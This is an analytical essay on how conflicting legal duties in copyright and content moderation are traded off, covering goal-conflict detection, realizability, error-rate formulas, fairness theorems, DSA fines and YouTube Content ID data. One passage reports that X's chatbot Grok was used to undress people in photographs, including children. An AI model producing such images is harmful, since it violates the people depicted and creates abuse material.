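1. Inconsistency: D, B and all the goals together imply a contradiction.
2. Minimality: if any one goal is left out, D, B and the remaining goals no longer imply a contradiction.
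3. Non-triviality: B is not simply the statement that at least one of the goals fails.

*Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking* (Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a mine pump that must be on when the water is high and off when there is methane. Both goals can be met as long as high water and methane never occur together. "High water and methane at the same time" is a boundary condition, because the pump would then have to be both on and off.

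A copyright filter might have two goals. The first is that the site blocks any upload that matches a reference file, and the second is that it never blocks a parody. The candidate is "an upload matches a reference file and is a parody". It meets the inconsistency condition because the site would have to both block the upload and not block it. It meets the minimality condition because the site could publish the upload if the first goal were dropped, or block it if the second were. It is also non-trivial because it describes only what a user uploaded, whereas "at least one goal fails" would describe a mistake by the site.

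The situation must also be possible in the environment. Here it is common, because a parody has to evoke an existing work and a musical parody often does so by playing part of it. A complete copy under an unreported licence is the same kind of boundary condition.

Software can search for boundary conditions if the goals are written in a suitable formal language. Degiovanni and colleagues' program builds a graph of all the ways the goals can be true together. Anything outside the graph violates at least one goal, so the program turns it into a candidate boundary condition and checks whether it is minimal. For the pump, it produced a more general candidate than the obvious one. A search cannot find a situation that the formal language has no terms for, so it will miss the unreported licence if the analyst never defines a term for "licensed".

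In the process *ACoRe* (2023) describes, the analyst finds a boundary condition, assesses how likely and how serious the conflict is, and then resolves it. *Goal-Conflict Likelihood Assessment based on Model Counting* proposes estimating likelihood by counting the system behaviours in which the conflict occurs. For a video site that is already running, a sample of real uploads would be better evidence, because a few of the possible behaviours can account for most of the traffic.

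The obvious way to resolve the parody conflict is to narrow the first goal, so that the site blocks an upload only if it matches a reference file and is not a parody. This removes the boundary condition, so both goals can be met whatever users upload. But the rule now requires the filter to identify parodies.

### What the system can observe

A specification is satisfiable if some course of events makes it true. It is realizable by a particular system if that system can follow a rule that makes it true using only the information available to the system. In symbols, let u be an upload and x(u) the part of it that the filter receives. The specification is satisfiable for every upload if:

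for every u, there is an action that is correct for u.

It is realizable only if:

there is one rule f such that, for every u, the action f(x(u)) is correct for u.

Someone who knew every fact could meet the specification by choosing the right action for each upload. The filter f cannot, because it must treat two uploads alike whenever it receives the same input for both. For example, it receives the same input when a song file is uploaded under an unreported licence as when the same file is uploaded without permission, but the specification requires it to publish the first upload and block the second. Copyright filtering therefore passes the satisfiability test, once the analyst has narrowed the blocking duty, but fails the realizability test.

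Choosing at random does not help. If the filter blocks such files with probability q, it wrongly blocks a share q of the licensed copies and misses a share 1 − q of the infringing ones, so the two shares always add up to 100%.

*Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration* (Letier and van Lamsweerde, 2002) gives a stricter definition. It describes each component of a system, whether software, a sensor or a person, by the variables it monitors and those it controls. A goal is realizable by a component if the component can follow a rule, based only on those variables, that allows exactly the behaviour the goal allows. A controller with no information about the water could ensure that a pump is on when the water is high by always keeping it on. Under this definition, that does not realize the goal, because it restricts the pump more than the goal does. Likewise, a site could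 satisfy the blocking duty, taken alone, by blocking every upload.

They also prove that a goal can be unrealizable for only five reasons. Strict versions of duties in copyright law can illustrate each one:

| Why a component cannot realize the goal | A strict copyright duty with this fault |
|---|---|
| It has no information about something the goal mentions | The filter must publish licensed uploads, but nobody has told it about the licences |
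| It does not control something the goal constrains | The site must hold a licence, which only the rightholder can grant |
| The goal depends on future events | The filter must block whatever a court will later find infringing |
| Outside events can make the goal impossible | The site must obey every claimed owner of a song, and two of them send opposite instructions |
| The goal has no deadline | The site must restore a lawful video at some point, so no delay ever counts as a breach |

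The actual law avoids some of these faults, for example by requiring only best efforts to obtain a licence. The requirement to distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads is harder to fix, because whether an upload is lawful can depend on facts outside the file and sometimes on a question that no court has yet decided.

The table can also guide the repair. Letier and van Lamsweerde discuss an autopilot that must enable reverse thrust when a plane is moving on the runway. The autopilot cannot detect this directly, so the designers use a wheel sensor and assume that the wheels turn whenever the plane is moving on the runway. This assumption fails if the plane aquaplanes. Germany's 15-second limit for audio extracts rests on a similar assumption, that short extracts are lawful. A button for uploaders to flag a parody is a different kind of sensor that depends on users' honesty and knowledge of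 the law. Such repairs produce a rule that software can follow and move the remaining conflict into an assumption that an auditor can check.

### How low both error rates can go

A court that follows the Advocate General would accept a negligible number of wrongful blocks, and a best-efforts duty allows some misses. The strict specification can therefore fail the realizability test even though the law leaves room to comply. The duties can be met together if the rates of wrongful blocks and misses can both be low enough at the same time.

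Suppose a classifier scores each upload, and the scores of lawful uploads follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of infringing uploads follow the same distribution shifted to a higher average, d′. The larger d′ is, the less the two distributions overlap. The site blocks every upload that scores above a threshold t. Let a be the largest share of lawful uploads that the site may block, and b the largest share of infringing uploads that it may miss.

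Write z(p) for the point that has a share p of the standard bell curve below it, so that z(0.99) is about 2.33. To keep wrongful blocks within a, the threshold must be at least z(1 − a). To keep misses within b, it must be no higher than d′ − z(1 − b). A threshold that satisfies both limits exists only if:

z(1 − a) + z(1 − b) ≤ d′

With a d′ of 3, a site that wrongly blocks 1% of lawful uploads misses about 25% of infringing ones. If it wrongly blocks 10%, it misses about 4%. To get both rates down to 1%, it would need a d′ of about 4.65, which is twice z(0.99). How common infringement is affects the number of people affected but not these rates. The table below shows the results for a d′ of 3 and a million uploads, of which 1,000 infringe copyright.

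| Share of lawful uploads blocked | Lawful uploads blocked | Infringing uploads missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,900 | 43 |
| 1% | 9,990 | 250 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 536 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 897 |

If "negligible" means ten wrongful blocks in a million uploads, this classifier lets through about 90% of the infringing material, and a rightholder could reasonably question whether that counts as best efforts. If the law allows no wrongful blocks at all, no finite d′ is large enough for a site that blocks any uploads. Even the better classifier, with both error rates at 1%, would block 9,990 lawful uploads and 990 infringing ones in a million, so about ten in eleven blocked uploads would be lawful.

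An analyst can also use the formula in reverse, to estimate d′ from measured error rates. At one threshold, the classifier in the opening section's example caught 95% of unlawful uploads and wrongly flagged 0.5% of lawful ones, which implies a d′ of about 4.2. At its higher threshold, it caught 80% and wrongly flagged 0.05%, which implies about 4.1. The two estimates should nearly agree if the bell curves describe the data well, and they do. With a d′ in this range, the classifier still cannot get both error rates down to 1%.

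Real scores rarely follow bell curves exactly, and the fit tends to be worst at the extremes, where the threshold has to be to keep wrongful blocks very rare. An analyst with enough labelled uploads can avoid assuming bell curves by trying every threshold on the data and recording both error rates. If no threshold keeps both rates within their limits, the classifier fails the test. This result covers only one classifier, so to show that the duties conflict, the analyst has to repeat the test on the best systems the site could obtain.

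### Measuring the two rates under the Digital Services Act

The test needs two error rates, and the law does not clearly oblige platforms to publish them. Article 15(1)(e) of the DSA requires reports on automated moderation to include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, point out that this lets platforms choose the measure and test data that make them look best. They argue on legal grounds that "accuracy" should mean precision and recall, because a wrongful removal interferes with freedom of expression, while a miss leaves people exposed to illegal content that the law is meant to protect them from. A single summary figure does not show which of the two errors a platform tends to make.

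Precision is a share of the blocked uploads, so an analyst has to convert it into a share of the lawful ones, using recall and the unlawful share of all uploads, p:

wrongful-block rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall

Recall is harder to measure because the site has to find what it missed. In a random sample of 10,000 uploads from the million above, only about ten would infringe copyright, far too few for a reliable estimate. Wei and colleagues recommend stratified sampling, in which a classifier groups posts by how suspicious they look and people check samples from each group, checking more where violations are likely. In simulations, this greatly reduced the checking needed for an estimate. They also tried the method on part of Reddit and found that the DSA's wording allowed several ways of reporting recall. For instance, the Act's definition of content moderation covers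 both illegal content and breaches of a company's own terms, and recall measured against those terms may be a poor measure of how well the company meets its legal duties.

A filter with good error rates can still treat individual users arbitrarily. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained language models to detect toxic text and varied only the random seed, a number that sets the starting point of training. The models were about equally accurate on average, but the decision on roughly 30% of the texts could change with the seed. Their decisions sometimes differed even on texts about which human reviewers were unanimous. These were RoBERTa models, which are much older than today's best, so the 30% may not apply to current systems. Still, two filters with the same error rates can block different parodies, which matters if each user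 is entitled to have a lawful upload remain available.

### A proved case: fairness between groups

The error-rate condition relies on an assumption about how scores are distributed. Fairness researchers have proved a conflict of the same kind without such an assumption. Their work grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Critics showed that its errors fell more heavily on Black defendants, and others replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend.

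Both claims could be true. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, stated the competing ideas of fairness as three conditions on a system that gives each person a probability:

- Calibration: within each group, of the people who receive a score of 70%, 70% really have the predicted property.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the property receive the same average score in both groups.
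- Balance for the positive class: people who do have the property receive the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a scoring system can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the property is equally common in both groups. The proof covers every method of assigning scores, including human judgment. Relaxing the conditions slightly does not help much, because a second theorem shows that a system can approximately meet all three only if the situation is close to one of these two cases.

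Alexandra Chouldechova reached a related result for yes-or-no decisions, and the conversion formula above shows why it holds. Suppose 10% of uploads from one group of users infringe copyright and 1% from another, and a filter has a precision of 80% and a recall of 75% for both groups. The filter wrongly blocks about 2.1% of lawful uploads from the first group but only 0.19% from the second, so a lawful uploader in the first group is eleven times as likely to be blocked. If a regulator also required equal rates of wrongful blocking, no filter with this precision and recall for both groups could comply.

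The exception for perfect prediction connects this result to realizability. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a procedure cannot distinguish people with the same data, even if they later behave differently. Prediction is therefore perfect only if people with the same data always behave the same way.

### What better models can change

Conflicts caused by errors of interpretation, such as missing the jokes in the parody, are largely temporary, because models keep improving. In the formula, a better model has a higher d′. With wrongful blocks held at 1%, raising d′ from 3 to 5 cuts the misses among 1,000 infringing uploads from 250 to about 4. A conflict found with last year's classifier may no longer exist, so the test is worth repeating whenever a better classifier becomes available.

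A more intelligent model cannot avoid errors caused by information missing from its input. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 infringing uploads are complete copies of songs, and that another 50 complete copies are lawful under licences that nobody reported. Assume the model judges everything else perfectly, but nothing in the files or descriptions indicates which copies are licensed. Blocking all 850 copies would wrongly block 50 lawful uploads, while publishing them all would miss 800 infringing ones.

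Whether this remaining conflict matters depends on how many wrongful blocks the law allows. Fifty wrongful blocks are about one in 20,000 of the lawful uploads in the million. If the law allows one in 10,000, the site can block all the copies and comply with both duties. If it allows none, the site has to publish all 850, which would be hard to describe as best efforts against piracy.

A register of licences, or a question to the uploader before publication, would help those 50 people more than a better model would. Either would change the system's inputs, so the analyst would have to run the realizability test again. Some missing facts are harder to supply. A register cannot record how a court will strike the fair balance that *Deckmyn* requires, and in private messaging the missing input may be the message itself, which the service cannot read if it is encrypted.

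## Predicting which duty gives way from penalties and deadlines

When no available system can fully meet two duties, an analyst can often predict which one will give way before seeing any data from the site. The legal ranking of the duties affects the company's choice of threshold only if it changes what the company's mistakes will cost.

### The cost threshold

Suppose a classifier estimates that an upload is illegal with probability p. If the site blocks the upload, it has made a mistake whenever the upload was lawful, which has probability 1 − p. Call the cost of that mistake c_wrong. If the site publishes the upload, it has made a mistake with probability p, at a cost of c_miss. A site that wants to keep its expected costs low will block when:

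(1 − p) × c_wrong < p × c_miss

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > c_wrong / (c_wrong + c_miss)

If leaving up an illegal upload costs a site as much as blocking a lawful one, the site minimizes its expected costs by blocking whatever is more likely illegal than not. If leaving up an illegal upload costs 50 times as much, the threshold for blocking drops to a 1/51 chance of illegality, or about 2%. The site would then block a parody video with a 10% chance of infringing copyright, and even uploads that are almost 98% likely to be lawful.

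The effect is large even when the software stays the same. Take the bell-curve classifier with a d′ of 3, and a million uploads of which 1,000 infringe copyright:

| Cost of a miss compared with a wrongful block | Site blocks above | Lawful uploads blocked | Infringing uploads missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times as much | 2% | about 6,200 | 308 |
| The same | 50% | 72 | 789 |
| One nineteenth as much | 95% | 1 | 963 |

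With misses at 50 times the cost, about nine in ten blocked uploads are lawful.

Human review adds a third option. Let r be the cost of one review, and assume that reviewers are always right. Publishing is cheaper than review if p × c_miss is less than r, and blocking is cheaper than review if (1 − p) × c_wrong is less than r. The site therefore sends an upload to a person only when:

r / c_miss < p < 1 − r / c_wrong

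Suppose a wrongful block costs the site €1, a miss €50 and a review 50 cents. The site publishes below 1%, blocks above 50% and pays for a review in between. If a review costs €2, that middle range disappears and the site goes back to blocking everything above 2%, because no company will spend €2 to avoid a mistake that costs it €1. When wrongful blocks cost the site little, it therefore blocks at a lower threshold and has no reason to pay for the reviewers who would have caught the errors.

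### What raises or lowers each cost

The legal part of each cost is the chance that someone pursues the mistake multiplied by what it costs the company if they do. Suppose rightholders pursue 5% of missed copies, costing the company €1,000 each time, and users pursue 1% of wrongful blocks, costing it €100 each time. The expected costs are then €50 per missed copy and €1 per wrongful block, a ratio of 50 to 1, although the penalties differ only by a factor of ten.

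So an analyst should ask who can see each mistake. A record company can search a site for copies of its song, and every copy it finds is evidence. A wrongful block leaves nothing on the site to find. The uploader knows about the block but may believe it was correct, and the people who would have watched the video do not know it existed.

Which duty gives way also depends on who can complain and with what resources. The record company has lawyers and a claim for damages, while the maker of the parody has only a joke that becomes less topical with delay. Peers notes that the case law has not yet clarified whether individuals can sue a very large platform for breaching the Digital Services Act or must leave enforcement to the Commission.

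A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. A safe harbour that covers only wrongful blocks reduces the legal part of c_wrong to zero, leaving only the business cost of annoying a user.

Deadlines affect the outcome mainly by changing r, the cost of review. A company with a week can queue doubtful items for its ordinary staff, but one with an hour needs people on duty day and night who can judge the law in every language its users write in. In the example above, if a shorter deadline raises r from 50 cents to €2, every upload between 2% and 50% moves from "check" to "block", even if both penalties stay the same.

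The formula predicts which duty will give way more reliably than it produces an exact figure. It assumes that the classifier's probabilities are accurate and that each mistake carries its own penalty. But the Digital Services Act fines companies for failures in their systems, so one more missed item may cost almost nothing until there are enough to attract an investigation.

### Why effort follows the measured duty

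The legal scholar Jack Balkin gives a reason to expect that wrongful blocks cost the operator little money. He uses the term collateral censorship for what happens when the state holds one private party liable for another's speech and the first party can block that speech. In *Old-School/New-School Speech Regulation* (2014), he argues that such a party will err on the side of caution and restrict even protected speech, because its own speech is not at stake. Most of the parody's value goes to its maker and its audience. The site earns perhaps a few cents from advertising and would have to pay any damages in full.

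Balkin's argument concerns single decisions. A model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, published in 1991, covers how a company divides its staff and money between duties. In their multitask model, an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure some of them better than others. A simplified version has a company putting effort e₁ into catching illegal uploads and e₂ into protecting lawful ones. It gains w₁ and w₂ for each unit of effort, through penalties avoided, and its costs C depend only on the total. It maximises:

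w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ − C(e₁ + e₂)

Moving an hour of an engineer's time from the second task to the first leaves C unchanged and changes the company's gain by w₁ − w₂. If w₁ is larger, every hour goes to catching illegal uploads, even though protecting lawful ones also brings some reward. Holmström and Milgrom give the example of teachers whose pay depends on test scores, who may neglect curiosity and creative thinking because tests don't measure them. They conclude that when an important task can't be measured, it can be better to weaken the incentive for the measurable one. They add that it may be better to give the two kinds of task to different people. For a video site, that would mean a team accountable only for wrongful blocks.

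The two tasks are not always rivals, because a better classifier reduces both kinds of error. Heavy fines for misses might therefore lead a site to invest in a tool that also spares more parodies, but they would still shift the threshold toward blocking. If the site with the 50-to-1 ratio improved its classifier from a d′ of 3 to 4, it would still block about 3,000 lawful uploads in the million, compared with 72 for the worse classifier under equal costs.

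### Three laws read for their incentives

The US Take It Down Act covers intimate images, including deepfakes, published without the subject's consent. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Playboy's removal page, *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, lists only four requirements for a request: a signature, enough information to find the image, contact details and a brief good-faith statement that there was no consent. The Act gives the person who posted the image no procedure for contesting the request.

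A breach of the duty to remove counts as a violation of a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule, with civil penalties above $50,000 per violation. In *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), the FTC asks victims to report any platform that has not acted after 48 hours, and in May it sent warning letters to a dozen websites. A platform that removes an image in good faith is not liable for doing so, even if the image later proves lawful. This protection applies only if the facts make the unlawful publication apparent, but American platforms were already largely free to remove what they liked, and no federal duty to keep lawful images online competes with the duty to remove. All the predictors therefore favor removal, and a platform has almost no legal reason to refuse a request that looks valid. How much harm this does depends on how many requests are false.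 If nearly all come from real victims, removing everything is close to what the law intends.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 contains competing duties. A service must have proportionate systems for taking illegal content down swiftly once it knows about it, and under section 22 it must have "particular regard" to users' freedom of expression when choosing safety measures. Under section 49, a service that adopts the measures recommended in the codes of practice from Ofcom, the communications regulator, counts as meeting its safety duties. If it adopts the recommended measures that include safeguards for free expression, it also counts as meeting the free-expression duty.

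This safe harbour covers both duties, so it favours over-blocking less plainly than the American one does. A service that follows Ofcom's codes has legally met its free-expression duty even if it removes thousands of lawful posts, so the outcome for users depends on how demanding the codes' safeguards for free expression are. Other parts of the Act tend to favour removal. Under section 192, a service must treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that the content is illegal, a standard well short of certainty. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and does not rule on individual users' complaints.

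Italy has the shortest deadline of the three. Under Law 93 of 2023, rightholders enter the domain names and IP addresses of illegal streams, mostly of football matches, into Piracy Shield, a platform run by the communications regulator AGCOM. Network providers must block each one within 30 minutes. That is too little time for a provider to investigate, and the law does not require it to. In effect, the rightholder sets the threshold for blocking. A football league loses subscribers when a pirate stream stays up, but a wrongful block harms people who have no connection to the league.

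Blocking one IP address can harm many strangers because unrelated websites may share it. In October 2024, Piracy Shield blocked a domain that delivers Google Drive files, and people across Italy lost access to their documents for hours. Raffaele Sommese and colleagues at the University of Twente later found hundreds of legitimate websites caught by the blocks. Zazoom Social News' *Piracy Shield come è cambiata la lotta alla pirateria online in Italia* (2026) reports a total of over 121,000 domain blocks and more than 20,000 actions against IP addresses. Dividing the researchers' count by these totals would not give an error rate, because blocking a single wrong IP address can take down many sites and the researchers could find only the affected sites visible to them.

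The penalties have gone to companies that blocked too little. AGCOM fined Cloudflare, an American company that provides network services to a large share of the world's websites, €14 million for not complying with Piracy Shield, and an administrative court in Rome upheld the fine in July 2026. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield*, Cloudflare will appeal and argues that the system lets private parties block large amounts of lawful content without real checks or a right of appeal. Cloudflare has an interest in making this argument, but Elisa Giomi, a member of AGCOM's board, also disputes the claim that the platform makes no mistakes. She cast the only vote against the fine, according to everyeye.it's *Non è vero che non sbaglia*.

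### The fines under the Digital Services Act

If wrongful blocks cost companies little, the enforcement record should contain few penalties for them. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) lists the three fines the Commission had issued under the Digital Services Act by 20 July 2026. The Commission appears to have issued no others by early December.

| Date | Company | Duty breached | Fine |
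|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | X | Transparency: misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertising database, obstacles to researchers | €120 million |
| May 2026 | Temu | Assessing the risk of illegal products | €200 million |
| July 2026 | AliExpress | Assessing and reducing the risk of illegal products | €550 million |

None of the three punished over-removal. About 86% of the money was for platforms' failure to deal with illegal goods. The rest concerned transparency, which can expose platforms that remove too much as well as those that remove too little.

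The Temu case also shows how much easier it is to prove that a marketplace missed an illegal product than that it wrongly removed a lawful one. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a mystery-shopping exercise in which a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained excessive chemicals or parts that could choke a child. Test purchases cannot find lawful products that have been wrongly removed. The remedy also measures missed illegal products. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu promised "reliable metrics" for whether its measures reduce the risk of illegal content. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, w₁ has gone up and w₂ has not changed.

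AliExpress received similar treatment. According to *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*, it had not properly assessed whether it employed enough reviewers, and it had overestimated how well its detection system worked. The decision gives marketplaces good reason to hire reviewers, which could reduce both kinds of error, and equally good reason to lower their thresholds.

Three decisions are weak evidence, however. Two of them concern shops, where over-removal harms sellers more than it harms public debate, and none fined a company for missing an individual item. The Commission could act against over-removal, because Article 14 of the Act requires platforms to apply their restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' fundamental rights. The lack of fines for over-removal may reflect the Commission's priorities or the difficulty of proof,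 so showing that platforms remove too much requires measuring outcomes.

The closest the Commission has come is a settlement with Meta on 30 November 2026, in which Meta paid no fine. The Commission's preliminary findings a year earlier covered how Facebook and Instagram users report illegal content and appeal removals. Reporting a post took 11 to 20 clicks and will now take two, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*. Users who appeal a removal will get a text box and can attach up to three supporting files, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026).

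Better appeals make users more likely to pursue a wrongful removal, which raises c_wrong. Easier reporting raises c_miss in the same way. Cutting the reporting process from 11 clicks to two seems to be the bigger change. If so, the settlement will lower Meta's threshold, even though half of the settlement was meant to protect people whose posts Meta removes.

### Pressures towards under-blocking

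Companies also lose money when they block, which counters the pressure to over-block described so far. In advertising, c_wrong can be much larger than c_miss, because the advertiser pays the platform and the victim of a scam is a third party. Reuters reported in November 2025, from internal documents, that Meta banned advertisers only if its systems were at least 95% certain that they were committing fraud, and charged suspicious advertisers below that level higher prices. Meta replied that the documents gave a selective view of its work. Taken at face value, the 95% threshold matches the formula's result for a company that thinks a wrongful ban costs 19 times as much as a missed fraudster, as in the last row of the earlier table.

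The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) fits that pattern. The Commission announced on 3 December that millions of scam advertisements had generated billions of impressions in the EU, and that Meta had failed to learn from experience even though the risk remained largely unchanged over four annual risk assessments. The finding is about weak safeguards and does not establish that Meta limited them to protect its revenue. Meta can still contest the finding, but if the Commission confirms it, a fine would raise the cost of missing scam advertisements.

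Even serious illegality does not guarantee strict blocking. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could have its chatbot, Grok, undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. An analyst who considered only legal penalties would have predicted heavy over-blocking. It is hard to tell from outside whether X weighed the consequences differently or released the feature without adequate safeguards, so an analyst should allow for negligence, which the formula does not include.

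Political pressure can quickly change the consequences a company expects from each choice. In January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, Meta announced that it would require much higher confidence before taking posts down, and estimated that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes. Mark Zuckerberg called the recent election a cultural tipping point towards speech. Governments can also try to reduce the penalty for a breach. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's attempt to have its €120 million fine annulled. That fine was for transparency failures, but any company that expects such help will also give less weight to the other fines in the Act.

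Concern about losing users or reputation can push a platform to block more or to block less. A site that keeps blocking a popular creator may lose the creator and the audience to a rival, while one full of fraud or abuse may lose advertisers. An unknown uploader has no such leverage. A single platform is therefore likely to set strict thresholds where the uploader brings in little money and a well-resourced party complains about missed violations, and lenient ones where the uploader is a paying advertiser or a star. An auditor can test this by submitting the same material from a new account and from a valuable one.

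## Measuring what gives way in copyright filtering

YouTube publishes more data on its copyright filter, Content ID, than is available for most compliance systems. The data are harder to interpret than those from a filter that only blocks or publishes, because Content ID also lets rightholders leave a matching video online and collect its advertising revenue.

### How Content ID works

A record company with access to Content ID sends YouTube reference files of its recordings. YouTube makes a digital fingerprint of each file and scans uploads for matches. When part of a video matches, the software automatically places a claim on the video. What happens next depends on settings the rightholder chose in advance. YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* lists three options:

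- Block: nobody can watch the video.
- Monetise: the video stays up with advertisements, and the rightholder receives revenue from them.
- Track: the video stays up, and the rightholder sees its viewing statistics.

The choice can vary by country, so the parody video with 40 seconds of a hit song could earn money for the record company in France and be unavailable in Austria. YouTube checks for matches during the upload, and the maker of the parody can cut out the song or dispute the claim before publishing.

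Few rightholders can use Content ID. According to YouTube's *How Content ID works*, they must own exclusive rights to a substantial body of material that users frequently upload. YouTube reported that 4,511 partners made 99.3% of all copyright claims and removal requests on the site in the second half of 2023. The company limits access because one faulty reference file can produce thousands of wrong claims. For example, a news channel submitted a broadcast containing NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover, and Content ID then claimed other channels' videos of the same footage, including NASA's own. The software matched the footage correctly but could not detect that the news channel did not own it.

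### What monetising does to the conflict

If the record company monetises the parody, the video stays available, as paragraph 7 of Article 17 requires, and the human review in paragraph 9 covers only decisions to block or remove. The maker of a lawful parody can therefore lose the income from it without the site breaching the wording of either paragraph.

EU law regulates blocking in detail but mostly leaves monetisation to the platforms' own rules. Senftleben, Quintais and Meiring (2023), in *How the EU Outsources the Task of Human Rights Protection*, call this gap a "legal vacuum". They object that the rightholder earns money from the user's creative work as well as from its own. The hit song plays for 40 of the parody's 180 seconds, but the advertisements run on the whole video, and YouTube shares the revenue with the uploader only "sometimes". They also object that users get nothing for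 their creativity when only rightholders can choose to monetise.

*Automated Copyright Enforcement Online* (Grosse Ruse-Khan, 2020) describes monetising videos as by far the norm and blocking them as the rare exception, because a blocked video earns nothing for anyone, while YouTube appears to keep 40% to 50% of the revenue from a monetised one. YouTube also has little financial reason to check whether a monetised video was lawful, since it can take a share whoever receives the rest.

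A user can recover the money by disputing the claim. If both sides want to monetise the video, it keeps earning during the dispute, and YouTube pays the winner afterwards. A user who does not dispute the claim does not get this payment.

YouTube blocks any Short (a brief, usually vertical video) that is between one and three minutes long and has an active claim, whether or not the rightholder chose to monetise it. If the parody's maker posted it as a Short, YouTube would block it even though the record company had been content to leave it up.

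### The latest figures

YouTube's figures for 2025 come from TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, a news report on the company's latest transparency report. The figures for the second half of 2023, which the debate over blocking relies on, come from YouTube itself.

| | Second half of 2023 | All of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 1,016,137,305 | 2,502,941,368 |
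| Claims disputed | 4,180,335 (0.41%) | 12,840,608 (0.51%) |
| Disputes resolved for the uploader | 66.39% | 67.42% |
| Appeals resolved for the uploader | 54.29% | 75% |
| Claims monetised | over 90% | over 90% |

Multiplying the 2025 disputes by the uploaders' success rate gives about 8.66 million claims released after a dispute, or 0.35% of all claims. The number of videos involved is probably smaller, because one video can have several claims.

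Courts see almost none of these cases. In 2025, 10,698 of 2.5 billion claims reached a counter notification, a legal request to restore a video, after which the rightholder must sue to keep the video offline. Fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit, so judges could rule on about a hundred claims at most.

All these figures are worldwide. Article 17 applies only in the EU, so they cannot show how often YouTube breaches it there.

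### Keller's estimate of wrongful blocking

Paul Keller had argued that protecting lawful uploads outranks blocking. YouTube's first report showed 3.7 million disputes in the first half of 2021, and he concluded in Wolters Kluwer's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* that "over-blocking is real". By 2024, in Wolters Kluwer's *Article 17*, he called it a real but "extremely marginal" problem, mainly because later reports showed that rightholders monetise more than 90% of claims.

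Keller's estimate uses a shortcut that YouTube introduced in September 2022. Eligible users whose videos are blocked can skip the ordinary dispute and go straight to an appeal, which the claimant must answer within seven days instead of 30. Users did this 94,343 times in the second half of 2023. About 55% of appeals succeeded, which implies about 50,000 wrongful blocks. Keller divided that by the 1.02 billion claims and got a false-positive rate of 0.005%.

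The denominator is too large, because most of those claims never blocked anything. An estimate of how often blocks are wrong should divide by the number of blocks. YouTube did not publish that number, but if rightholders monetised over 90% of claims, they blocked at most a tenth, or about 102 million. The rate then rises tenfold, to about 0.05%, and would be higher if many of the remaining claims only tracked videos.

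The numerator is uncertain too. Uploaders won 97,175 of all 179,008 appeals, or 54.29%. Of the 179,008 appeals, 84,665 came from users who had first lost an ordinary dispute, and the other 94,343 were direct. The number of successful direct appeals could be anywhere from 12,510, if all the users who had lost a dispute won their appeals, to 94,343, if every direct appeal succeeded. Keller's 50,000 is a reasonable guess within that range.

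Keller's figure of 50,000 wrongful blocks has a larger omission. It leaves out blocks that users successfully challenged through the ordinary dispute process. In that process, 2,775,188 claims failed, but YouTube did not report how many of them were blocks. If a tenth were, they would add about 278,000 wrongful blocks to Keller's figure. The table shows how much each assumption changes the estimate.

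| Assumption | Wrongful blocks | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keller's calculation | 51,000 | 1,016 million claims | 0.005% |
| A tenth of claims are blocks | 51,000 | 102 million blocks | 0.05% |
| A hundredth of claims are blocks | 51,000 | 10 million blocks | 0.5% |
| A tenth of claims and a tenth of successful disputes are blocks | 329,000 | 102 million blocks | 0.32% |

All of these rates, including those for Content ID disputes, leave out a separate filter. When a rightholder gets a video removed through YouTube's public web form, it can also ask YouTube to block further copies. YouTube stopped more than four million uploads this way in the same six months, before they went online. Article 17(4)(c) requires this prevention of repeat uploads.

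Keller also pointed out that uploaders dispute automatic claims about half as often as rightholders' manual claims. In the second half of 2023, they disputed 0.42% of automatic claims and 0.97% of manual ones, and TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* gives a similar gap for the following year. But rightholders make manual claims on videos that the software missed, sometimes because the extract was brief. Brief extracts are more likely to be lawful quotations, so the gap may reflect differences between the videos more than the software's accuracy.

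Even the highest rate in the table is below 1%, so correcting the arithmetic does not refute Keller's conclusion. A more basic weakness is that his estimate counts a block as wrongful only if the user objected and won. Keller himself described YouTube's reporting as somewhat selective and thought disputes over monetisation affected users much more than blocking did.

### Why a dispute rate is not an error rate

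The share of claims that users successfully dispute equals the share of wrong claims only if users dispute every wrong claim, every such dispute succeeds, and no user successfully disputes a correct claim. None of these conditions is likely to hold.

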